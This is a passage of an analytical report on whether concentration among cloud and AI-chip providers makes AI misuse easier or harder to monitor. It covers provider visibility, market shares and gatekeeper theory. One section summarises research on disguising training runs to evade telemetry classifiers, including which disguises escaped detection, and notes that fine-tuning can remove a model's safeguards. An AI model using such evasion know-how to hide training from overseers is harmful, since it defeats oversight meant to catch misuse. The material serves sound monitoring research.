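# Does concentration among cloud and compute providers make AI misuse easier or harder to monitor?

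## What can a compute provider see of its customers' use of AI?

Building and running an advanced AI system takes a great deal of computing power, and many of the organizations that need it rent it. A compute provider is a company that gives others access to computing power, usually by renting out chips in its data centers. The largest data-center owners (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle) are called hyperscalers. Newer and smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds. Because a few companies own most of the world's AI chips, some researchers and governments think those companies could check who their customers are, notice when someone uses AI for serious harm (to break into computer networks, say, or to develop a pathogen) and cut that person off. Others think that relying on so few companies would create a weak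 point and concentrate power that could be abused. Both views depend on how much of a customer's activity a provider can observe.

### Renting chips and renting models

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer runs data through the model (the forward pass), works out how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), adjusts the weights and repeats. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks or months. Inference means running a finished model on a prompt to produce a response, which requires only the forward pass. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of data, which takes far less computing than the original training.

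A customer can rent raw computing power, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and run its own software on it. The provider usually places a layer of control software, called a hypervisor, between the customer and the machine, but some customers rent a whole "bare metal" server and supply all the software themselves. A customer can also rent access to a hosted model, which the developer or a cloud company runs and the customer reaches over the internet, as with ChatGPT. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without a host.

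One level often runs on top of the other. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting model weights from theft, describes the usual arrangement, in which the company that offers the model controls the software, while a cloud company owns the servers and the links between the chips. A prompt to a hosted model may therefore run on hardware whose owner has no dealings with the user.

### Four routes to misuse

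Someone who wants to do harm with AI has four routes open:

- training a dangerous model on rented chips, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing one
- abusing a hosted model, by getting it to help with something its operator forbids
- running an open-weight model on rented chips
- running a model on one's own hardware

The operator of a hosted model has by far the fullest view, since prompts and responses pass through its servers in readable form. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the May 2026 documentation of four large services (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock). All four count the tokens, or fragments of text, in each request, tie requests to an account, filter the model's output and keep records for a limited time. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models.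 OpenAI also offers a zero-retention option, which presumably leaves live filtering as the main way to catch misuse. Sometimes two firms check the same traffic. When customers send images to Anthropic's models on Google's platform, Google runs its own check for suspected child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filters.

Only the company or person running the model has this view. A cloud company that rents servers to a model developer does not have it unless it also hosts the model.

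An IaaS provider knows much more about who its customers are than about what they do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts this knowledge into layers, based on interviews with providers and published privacy policies. The outermost layer is identity: names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and devices. Providers already collect all of this, but customers can fake much of it. The next layer is billing records, which show what hardware the customer requested and how many hours it ran. Customers can hardly falsify these, because the provider allocates the machines. Providers also have technical data on the cluster, the group of linked servers that work on a task together, including how much power it draws and how much traffic flows between its servers. Some also measure how heavily the individual chips and their memory are used, though this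 is difficult on bare-metal rentals. Providers normally can't see the innermost layer, the customer's code and data.

According to Heim and colleagues, providers do not open customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them. This rule limits what providers do, but they still have physical access to the data. *CloakLM* points out that a model in service sits unchanged in the chips' memory for long periods, exposed to whoever operates the infrastructure. So IaaS providers don't see customer data partly because they choose not to look, for good commercial and legal reasons, and a court order can override that choice in a given case.

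The provider also lacks the same information for two of the four routes. Suppose one customer runs an open-weight model on rented chips to summarize medical records, and another runs the same model to write malicious software. The provider would have both customers' names, invoices and similar patterns of load, but couldn't tell from these which one was writing the malicious software.

Private hardware has no compute provider, so there are no provider records of how it is used. Ansari writes that there is "no shared monitoring substrate" when someone runs an open-weight model on a personal computer outside any network that could monitor it. An earlier survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), notes that power consumption and infrared imaging can reveal a large undeclared data center, but that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads,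 such as a climate simulation. Neither method would detect a desktop computer.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should act as intermediaries between AI companies and governments, roughly as banks do in preventing money laundering. They divide this job into four roles, which require providers to see different amounts of their customers' activity.

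As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft, using locks and guards as well as firewalls. The paper rates current practice as adequate against opportunistic attackers but inadequate against well-resourced ones, such as state-backed hacking groups. As a record keeper, the provider records who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards. Heim and colleagues call this highly feasible because providers already keep such records for billing.

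As a verifier, the provider plays a more active role. It checks that customers are who they say they are and that their activity matches what they have declared. For example, it might check that a company that reported several small training runs did not carry out one large one. This role includes know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Finally, as an enforcer, the provider limits or withdraws access.

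A compute provider can stop misuse that it could not have detected itself. It controls the machines, so it can shut off any account, including one it had no reason to suspect until the police called. However, it cannot shut off a particular model everywhere customers run it without looking at their code or data. The police or someone else must first connect the harm to an account, and record keeping may matter more for that than sophisticated detection.

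The proposal covers only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the few customers with enough hardware to train or deploy them. Its definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models. It does cover companies that run AI in their own data centers, which are both customer and provider and so have an obvious incentive not to report themselves.

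### Inferring the work from the load

A compute provider can learn quite a lot about a customer's work from billing and power data, and verification would be of little use without this information. Workload classification is the attempt to infer what kind of task a customer is running without reading its content.

The crudest method uses the bill. Computing work comes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and an upper limit on a customer's total follows from a multiplication:

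total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak in actual use × seconds

Heim and colleagues give the example of around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak. At a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, that comes to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, above the 10^26 reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. Very few customers rent on this scale, so the provider can ignore nearly everyone else. But the provider can't tell from the total whether the customer used it for one large training run, ten small ones or a busy chatbot, because all three can produce the same bill.

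Finer methods rely on the pattern of use. Training keeps chips busy at a fairly constant rate, sends characteristic traffic between servers and exchanges little with the outside internet, while inference tends to rise and fall. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, explain that training on a given amount of text uses about three times the energy of inference on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. This physical difference is hard to avoid. For whole data centers, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements in which training servers reached peak power together, leaving about 3% of power headroom, compared with about 21% for inference.

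Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads of ten model types with 95% accuracy, but they advise caution because the researchers had generated most of the test data themselves, on a small range of hardware, and none of the workloads were disguised. Rahman and Tajdari tested disguised workloads. They recorded nine basic readings per second (power, temperature, memory use and the like) during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, and trained a classifier to detect whether a chip was training a model. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on the results. It reached 98.2% accuracy overall, but it detected between 43% and 87% of training when the disguises were designed with knowledge of its inner workings and were of a kind it had not been trained on.

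The classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised cases when training was spread over several GPUs, as any large run must be. It performed worst on a light form of fine-tuning in which small updates were scattered among ordinary inference on a single chip. Large-scale training is thus hard to hide from a provider that looks for it, but small-scale tampering with an existing model is much easier to hide. This is a problem because fine-tuning can be enough to disable a model's safeguards.

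False alarms are the other difficulty. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work. At that rate, a provider that screened 10,000 non-training jobs would flag about 300, a large number to report to a regulator. Providers can raise the threshold, or screen only the largest clusters and question customers before reporting them, as Heim and colleagues suggest. Even a correct classification identifies only the type of work. Power and temperature readings can't distinguish training a model on pathogen data from training one on recipes.

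All of this assumes that the readings are genuine, which is reasonable in an ordinary cloud rental, where the provider controls the hypervisor and the hardware. On private hardware, the owner controls the software that reports the readings and can forge them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) similarly notes that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to get around this by clamping a probe onto the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From five seconds of current measurements, they could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, and the disguises they tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. However, the experiment used a single GPU, and an inspector would need physical access to the machine. The method might therefore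 suit a treaty between states, but it would not help monitor a person with a computer at home.

### Confidential computing

With confidential computing, customers rely on a technical barrier, rather than the provider's promise, to keep the provider from seeing their code and data. The chip sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The area can also issue a cryptographic statement of what software it is running, so the customer can check that nobody has tampered with it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing and that Google Cloud offers it to customers. Earlier tests cited there found that the technology added delay when moving data between the main processor and the GPU and reduced throughput.

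This changes less for an IaaS provider than one might expect, because the provider did not normally read the content anyway and can still see the customer's identity, bill and power draw. But it can no longer read the content even when it has reason to, for instance under a court order. Heim and colleagues also see an opportunity, because a customer could use the same technology to prove that it ran a required safety test, or left a certain dataset out of training, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had yet fully validated such proofs in commercial use.

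Providers have more visibility to lose with hosted models, the route of the four through which they now see the most. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes a system that would keep both prompts and responses from the cloud, to protect personal, financial and health data. If services adopted something similar without building abuse checks into the protected area, providers would see almost as little of how customers use hosted models as they see with IaaS. That has not happened so far. Ansari found confidential inference available as rented infrastructure but not through the model interface of any of the four services.

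### Watching models while they run

Most proposals for using compute providers as monitors focus on training, which takes large amounts of computing power and is done by few customers. But much misuse involves no training. Developers and users can also now get better results from an existing model by giving it more computing power when they run it, for example to reason for longer or try many answers.

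In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider three ways a cloud company could monitor for misuse. It could check customers' identities. It could also scan content automatically and keep logs only when a high-precision filter detects something like pathogen development. They think this could work for models that the company hosts, but might have to wait for advances in confidential computing where customers rent hardware and run their own models. Finally, the company could look for unusual spikes in inference, which might in principle reveal someone searching large amounts of code for security holes. They doubt that such a search would stand out from legitimate heavy use, and suggest combining the signals, so that a content warning together with a spike would justify a closer look unless the activity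 fits the known business of a verified customer. They also say that nobody has yet investigated in depth whether any of this is commercially, technically or legally feasible.

Ansari is more optimistic about the tools but no more optimistic about their reach. Of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, fifteen already have some commercial basis. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, three against a highly capable one, and none against a state that operates the model itself. This is because nearly all of them rely on a cooperative operator between the user and the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and rents the chips to run it is both user and operator, and doesn't have to install any of these mechanisms.

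The table sets out the normal position on each route, without a court order or any special arrangement.

| Route | Who could watch | What they normally see | What stays hidden | What narrows the view further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a dangerous model on rented chips | IaaS provider | Identity, billing, chip-hours, cluster layout, network traffic; often that training is under way | Code, training data, purpose | Small-scale fine-tuning, disguised workloads, bare-metal rental |
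| Abusing a hosted model | Operator of the model | Account, prompts, responses, volume of use | The user's true intent; what happens outside the service | Zero-retention options; confidential inference, if services adopt it |
| Running an open-weight model on rented chips | IaaS provider | Identity, billing, chip-hours, network traffic; perhaps that inference is under way | Prompts, responses, usually which model it is | Small scale, resemblance to legitimate use, confidential computing |
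| Running a model on one's own hardware | No provider | Nothing; outsiders may detect a very large site by its power use or heat | Everything else | Small scale, forged telemetry |

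## How concentrated are cloud services and AI chips?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive about 60% of the world's spending on cloud services. Those three, together with Meta and Oracle, own about 70% of the computing power in AI chips. The difference between these measures matters a good deal for monitoring, because the spending figure includes many services unrelated to AI, and the chip figure includes chips that their owners never rent out.

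### Shares of the cloud market

The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimates that companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services from July to September 2026, as reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, had 3%. Anthropic, CoreWeave and the software company Salesforce had 2% each. Another twelve companies, including OpenAI, Huawei and Tencent, had around 1% each.

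The three leaders' combined share rose from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 62% a year later and 63% a year after that, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It stayed at about 63% until the middle of 2026, then fell back to 61%.

| Quarter | Market | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $107 billion | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
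| Q4 2025 | $119 billion | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| Q2 2026 | $143 billion | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| Q3 2026 | $168 billion | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

(The shares for the third quarter of 2025 add up to 62% rather than 63% because of rounding.) One quarter is weak evidence of a change in direction, and rounding could explain part of the fall. Amazon's cloud sales grew 39% over the year, but the market grew 55%.

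The market total in Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) covers IaaS, platform as a service (ready-made tools, such as databases, on which customers build their own software) and hosted private cloud (computing that a provider runs for a single customer). A retailer that stores its sales records with Amazon adds to Amazon's share, just as a laboratory that trains a model there does, so the shares are only a loose guide to who rents out AI chips. The shares also depend on how the analyst defines the market. In public cloud services alone, which many customers share, the three leaders had 67% in the second quarter of 2026. The research firm Omdia, in a release on Business Wire, gave Google 11% of the market in the third quarter of 2025, two points less than Synergy did.

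### The concentration index

Economists often summarize a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones. With Synergy's rounded shares for the third quarter of 2026, the sum is:

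| Companies | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26² | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19² | 361 |
| Google | 16² | 256 |
| Alibaba and Oracle | 2 × 4² | 32 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3² | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 3 × 2² | 12 |
| Twelve companies at about 1% | 12 × 1² | 12 |
| Total | | 1,358 |

The index is therefore about 1,360. The companies in the table account for 90% of the market, and the remaining 10% would add at most ten points if no other company had more than 1%. Rounding matters more, because the index would move by about 60 points if the true shares of all three leaders were half a percentage point higher or lower.

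The US government's 2023 Merger Guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800, and the Justice Department describes the range from 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated. The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration's competition agencies decided to keep these guidelines. The cloud market is moderately concentrated by this standard. Its five largest companies contributed 1,325 points in the third quarter of 2026, down from 1,435 a year earlier. Amazon's falling market share subtracted 165 points, and Google's growing share added 87.

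I would not rely heavily on the label. Competition agencies use the index to judge whether a merger might let companies raise prices, and they first have to define a market in which customers could realistically switch between sellers. Worldwide cloud services, from storage to AI training, may not form such a market. If the three leaders had the same sizes relative to one another in public cloud as in the whole market, they alone would have contributed about 1,590 points to the public cloud index in the second quarter of 2026.

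Counting companies is perhaps more useful for monitoring. Three companies take 61% of cloud spending, nine take 78%, and 21 take about 90%. Seven of those 21 are Chinese. A government could therefore reach most of the market through a handful of companies, but covering nearly all of it would involve many more, including several beyond any one government's reach.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. To convert another chip, Epoch divides that chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on this measure, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.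 The conversion doesn't account for other differences between chips that affect performance on a given task.

No public register lists who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. According to its methodology, it first uses chip makers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides Nvidia's sales among buyers. Nvidia regularly tells investors roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, and financial analysts estimate how much each of them buys. Epoch checks these estimates against the companies' investment spending. For example, analysts had given Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data center sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's investment than the year before, which Epoch thought unlikely, so it raised the share to about 13%. It put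 Microsoft at 21%, Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and Oracle at 7% to 8%.

These percentages leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which Epoch AI assigns to those two companies. The five hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia computing power but 71% of the total. At the end of 2025, Google held more AI computing power than any other company because of its own chips, according to Epoch.

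The largest owner outside the five is probably CoreWeave, with about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. xAI's data centers had about 550,000. Each of the four largest hyperscalers owned between about 2.2 and 3.9 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia computing power, roughly four to seven times as much as xAI, not counting any chips they designed themselves.

Epoch knows much less about the other owners. It has no full breakdown of who owns roughly a quarter of Nvidia computing power. Neoclouds may hold most of it, and there are at least dozens of them. That quarter amounts to several million H100-equivalents, many times the 60,000 chips in Heim and colleagues' example of a frontier training run.

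Some of Epoch AI's publications give a lower figure for the five hyperscalers. The newsletter announcing its ownership data put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The 71% estimate also starts higher, at 63%, so Epoch seems to have revised its data, and the gap between two-thirds and 71% is not evidence of growth. Both versions show a rise of six to eight points over two years. The 71% estimate stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch had not finalized its data for early 2026.

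A rise of that size is plausible but not certain. The split of Nvidia's sales among companies relies heavily on a few analyst estimates from 2024 and early 2025. Epoch also records chips when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

### Owners, sellers and users

The same company often owns chips, rents them out and uses them, but these are separate roles. In its guide to the ownership data, Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, not to the AI developer that runs its models on them. The table shows how much the roles can differ.

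| Company | Owns AI chips | Sells to outside customers | Rents from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | More than any other company | Chips and hosted models | Yes, from SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Many | Chips and hosted models | Yes, from neoclouds |
| Meta | Many | No cloud division as of early 2026 | Yes, from Google and CoreWeave |
| SpaceX/xAI | Yes, mostly in two large sites | Chips, to Anthropic and Google among others | In the past, from Oracle |
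| OpenAI | Very few | Hosted models | Yes, from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave among others |
| Anthropic | Very few | Hosted models | Yes, from Amazon, Google and SpaceX among others |

Meta's chips are a large part of the 71%, but the public cannot rent them. The public also cannot rent the chips Google uses for search, advertising and its own AI research. The 71% therefore overstates how much rentable capacity the five companies control. Nobody outside the companies knows by how much, because they do not publish how they divide their chips between internal work and customers.

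For hosted models, who runs the models matters more than who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), so the order of the first two is uncertain. Epoch AI had direct figures only for OpenAI, which has disclosed how much electrical power its computing fleet draws. Epoch AI found that the leading developers together still use a minority of the world's AI computing power, but that their share is growing.

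OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to depend less on cloud providers. Both were reportedly interested in investing in their own computing capacity, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. If these plans go ahead, a developer such as Anthropic will more often run its models on its own hardware. In those cases, no separate cloud company would have records of its activity.

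Resale makes it even harder to tell who is using the chips. Microsoft rents some of its AI capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers. The neocloud's customer is then Microsoft, and only Microsoft has a contract with the company that uses the chips. If a rule required every chip owner to check its customers, the neocloud would check Microsoft but not that company. The check has to happen where the end customer signs up, which may be one or two companies away from the owner.

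### Chinese providers and where the chips are

The seven Chinese companies in Synergy's list have around 10% of the world cloud market, with Alibaba well ahead of the others. Their share of advanced chips is harder to establish. Epoch estimates that customers in mainland China had bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips through official channels since 2022, and that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server manufacturers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. Chinese companies also use Huawei's chips, and some reportedly rent American chips in other countries, a practice US rules still allowed in early 2026. Oracle's customers, for instance, include ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

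A government has more power over data centers on its own territory, so location matters as well as ownership. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) mapped where customers of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent could rent GPUs in October 2023. It counted cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centers near a particular city. The six providers had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. Of those 101 regions, 27 were in China, 22 in the United States and 52 in the rest of the world.

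The best chips were in far fewer places. Only nine regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's most powerful chip, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Export controls could explain why China had none, but not why most other countries also had only older chips. The researchers suggest that Nvidia's distribution network was strongest in the United States, and that early demand there led providers to keep building in the same places.

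The map is now three years old, and it counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen GPUs counts the same as one with tens of thousands. It also leaves out neoclouds and Google's own chips. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would or could give a figure. But the experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type, which would make the real distribution more uneven than the map shows. The United States accounted for 44% of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy data reported by the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026).

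A follow-up study, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), separates a country's control over AI computing into three levels: whether the data centers are on its territory, whether its companies own them, and whether its companies supply the chips. A data center in São Paulo with an American owner and American chips would give Brazil the first level of control and the United States the other two. Both governments might then have some claim to the provider's records, because US law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

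### Which way the market is moving

Nvidia's sales, the most recent evidence on chip ownership, suggest that ownership is shifting away from the hyperscalers. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the quarter to October 2026, while all other customers bought $47.5 billion, or 44% (Tunguz, 2026, *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*). Sales to those other customers had grown 195% in a year, compared with 110% for the data center business as a whole (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*). These growth rates imply that the other customers' share was only about 31% a year earlier.

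Much of this demand comes from neoclouds, nine of which are now among the 40 largest cloud providers by revenue. Some comes from what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States promote and companies usually own. These projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. New purchases can quickly change the overall pattern of ownership because the industry is growing so fast, with Epoch estimating that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

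But Nvidia's figures exclude Google's and Amazon's own chips. The hyperscalers could buy a falling share of Nvidia's output and still keep their share of all AI computing power if they make up the difference with their own chips. Epoch cites one industry estimate that they also pay about 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for Nvidia servers.

The neoclouds' advance may already be slowing. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that customers other than hyperscalers would make up about half of the data center business (Fortune, 2026), but their share fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in the following quarter. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, links the drop to Nvidia's tighter financing terms for neoclouds, many of which need its help to pay for chips. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

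## Why might fewer providers make monitoring easier?

If many of the newer cloud companies fail or merge, as Dinsdale expects, monitoring could become easier. Regulators would have fewer firms to supervise, and each remaining firm could spread the cost of an abuse team over more customers. Each firm would also have seen more past offenders, so it could recognize more of them when they returned. If one firm refused a customer, that customer would lose access to more of the supply. A market could have only some of these advantages, and all of them matter more for some kinds of misuse than for others.

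### Concentration in chip making and in cloud rental

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out a general case for governing AI through computing power. They argue that four properties make it easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models:

- **Detectability:** large AI projects need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.
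- **Excludability:** a chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep other people from using it, whereas anyone with a copy of a data file can copy it again.
- **Quantifiability:** people can count chips and measure what they do.
- **Supply chain concentration:** a few companies dominate several of the steps needed to produce AI chips.

The last property is mostly about manufacturing, not cloud companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs. Sastry and colleagues mention cloud services only briefly, as another link that a few large providers dominate. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, also describe the supply chain as most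 concentrated in design, equipment and fabrication, but still significantly concentrated among compute providers.

A government with power over TSMC or ASML can influence which countries get advanced chips. But neither company deals with the person who rents a few of those chips for a weekend. Only the compute provider can check that person, and there are many more compute providers than makers of lithography machines.

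Concentrated chip manufacturing could still make monitoring easier in a fragmented cloud market. Sastry and colleagues discuss a registry to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of advanced chips. A regulator could use it to find thirty small compute providers through the records of one or two chip makers, but would miss smuggled chips.

Sastry and colleagues also limit their argument to large-scale computing. They expect control over computing power to work less well for small deployments, especially when anyone can download the model.

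### Gatekeepers and hubs

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman developed a theory of when governments should make one party responsible for stopping another's misconduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, was concerned with people such as accountants and lawyers, who can disrupt a client's fraud by refusing to cooperate. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions for imposing such a duty:

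1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. Gatekeepers lack enough private reason to stop it themselves.
3. They can prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers' "preferences and market alternatives".
4. Legal rules can lead them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Concentration mainly affects the third and fourth conditions. With fewer sellers, a wrongdoer has fewer alternatives, and a larger seller can spend less per customer to detect misconduct.

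Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers by what they do. A whistleblower reports suspected misconduct, a bouncer refuses people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. An IaaS provider is well placed to act as a bouncer because it knows the customer's name and bill. The operator of a hosted model can also act as a chaperone because it can read the prompts and responses.

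Zittrain's history describes how file sharing lost its gatekeeper. Early services ran through central websites or servers, which courts could order a company to shut down or change. Later software connected users directly. The US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against the file-sharing company Grokster had no practical effect on how people distributed and used that kind of software. Similarly, concentration among cloud companies would not create a gatekeeper for someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

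In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) study a related kind of power, which governments gain when money or information flows through a few hubs. A government can use a hub to learn what others are doing from the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). For either use, it needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it exercise that authority. The United States and its allies had the authority and institutions to use SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, in both ways. For the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but lacked institutions for demanding that they cut another country off.

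A cloud provider that rents out chips can cut a customer off at once but sees little of what the customer does with them. This is almost the reverse of the internet case, where monitoring users is easier than cutting them off. A company that hosts a model can both monitor how customers use it and cut them off.

There is good reason to doubt that the cloud is a hub in this sense. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks use it, and it can't easily leave on its own. A customer who rents ten chips gains little from a provider's other customers and can take the same work elsewhere. Farrell and Newman say their theory probably doesn't apply to commodities with many suppliers and no need for a shared network. Small rentals closely resemble such a commodity, but a cluster of 60,000 linked chips does not, because few companies can supply one.

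### Fewer firms to supervise

Export controls show why regulators might want to deal with fewer firms. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces these controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. They think that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. AI chips often reach customers through a few major distributors, which sell to a large and scattered network of smaller resellers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the paper trail of every chip through that network would not be feasible.

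A regulator can also make a large firm do some of the regulator's work. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes rules that require companies to include a right of inspection in their contracts with other businesses, and to put pressure on those that break the law. He sees this as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme would give companies broad authority without accountability.

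How much work a regulator saves when there are fewer providers depends on what it inspects. Reviewing one company's procedures takes less work than reviewing thirty companies'. But a merger doesn't reduce the number of data centers or customers, so a regulator that visits data centers or samples customer accounts saves much less.

Large firms can also be hard to inspect. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already shipped, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

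### Abuse teams and repeat offenders

An abuse team has some costs that barely depend on the number of customers, such as building detection software and having specialists on call. If these fixed costs are F, the provider has m customers, and checking each customer costs a further v, then:

cost per customer = F/m + v

If F is $10 million a year, a provider with a million customers pays $10 per customer, and one with 5,000 pays $2,000. A small provider might reasonably decide it can't afford the team. The variable cost v doesn't fall in the same way, because someone still has to review each suspicious account.

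A provider that can afford an abuse team may still choose not to pay for one, since most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. The law can even discourage monitoring. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s. One court ruled for the online service CompuServe because it believed, wrongly, that CompuServe could not screen what users uploaded. Another treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy did screen, and acknowledged that the company might respond by screening less. Congress later overrode the second decision, but a law that punished cloud companies for what their abuse teams found could create the same incentive.

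Small providers can also share fixed costs without merging, by buying customer checks from a specialist. Avellar and Grunewald name several companies that already sell automated checks of customers' ownership and business links. These checks are limited by the quality of their data, and might miss someone who hides behind a complicated corporate structure.

The advantage in recognizing repeat offenders is easier to measure. Suppose an offender opens two accounts, each time picking a provider with a probability equal to its market share. If the shares, written as fractions, are s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability that both accounts are with the same provider is s₁² + s₂² + …, which equals the Herfindahl-Hirschman index divided by 10,000. With the cloud market's index of about 1,360, the offender would return to a provider that already had a record of them about 14% of the time. The figure would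 be 33% for three equal providers and 3% for thirty.

Even 14% is probably too high, because someone Amazon has banned will try another company. The offender may also return with a different name and a stolen card, and a large customer database may not reveal this. More data helps only if the misuse leaves traces in it, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse through heavy inference does.

### How much one refusal achieves

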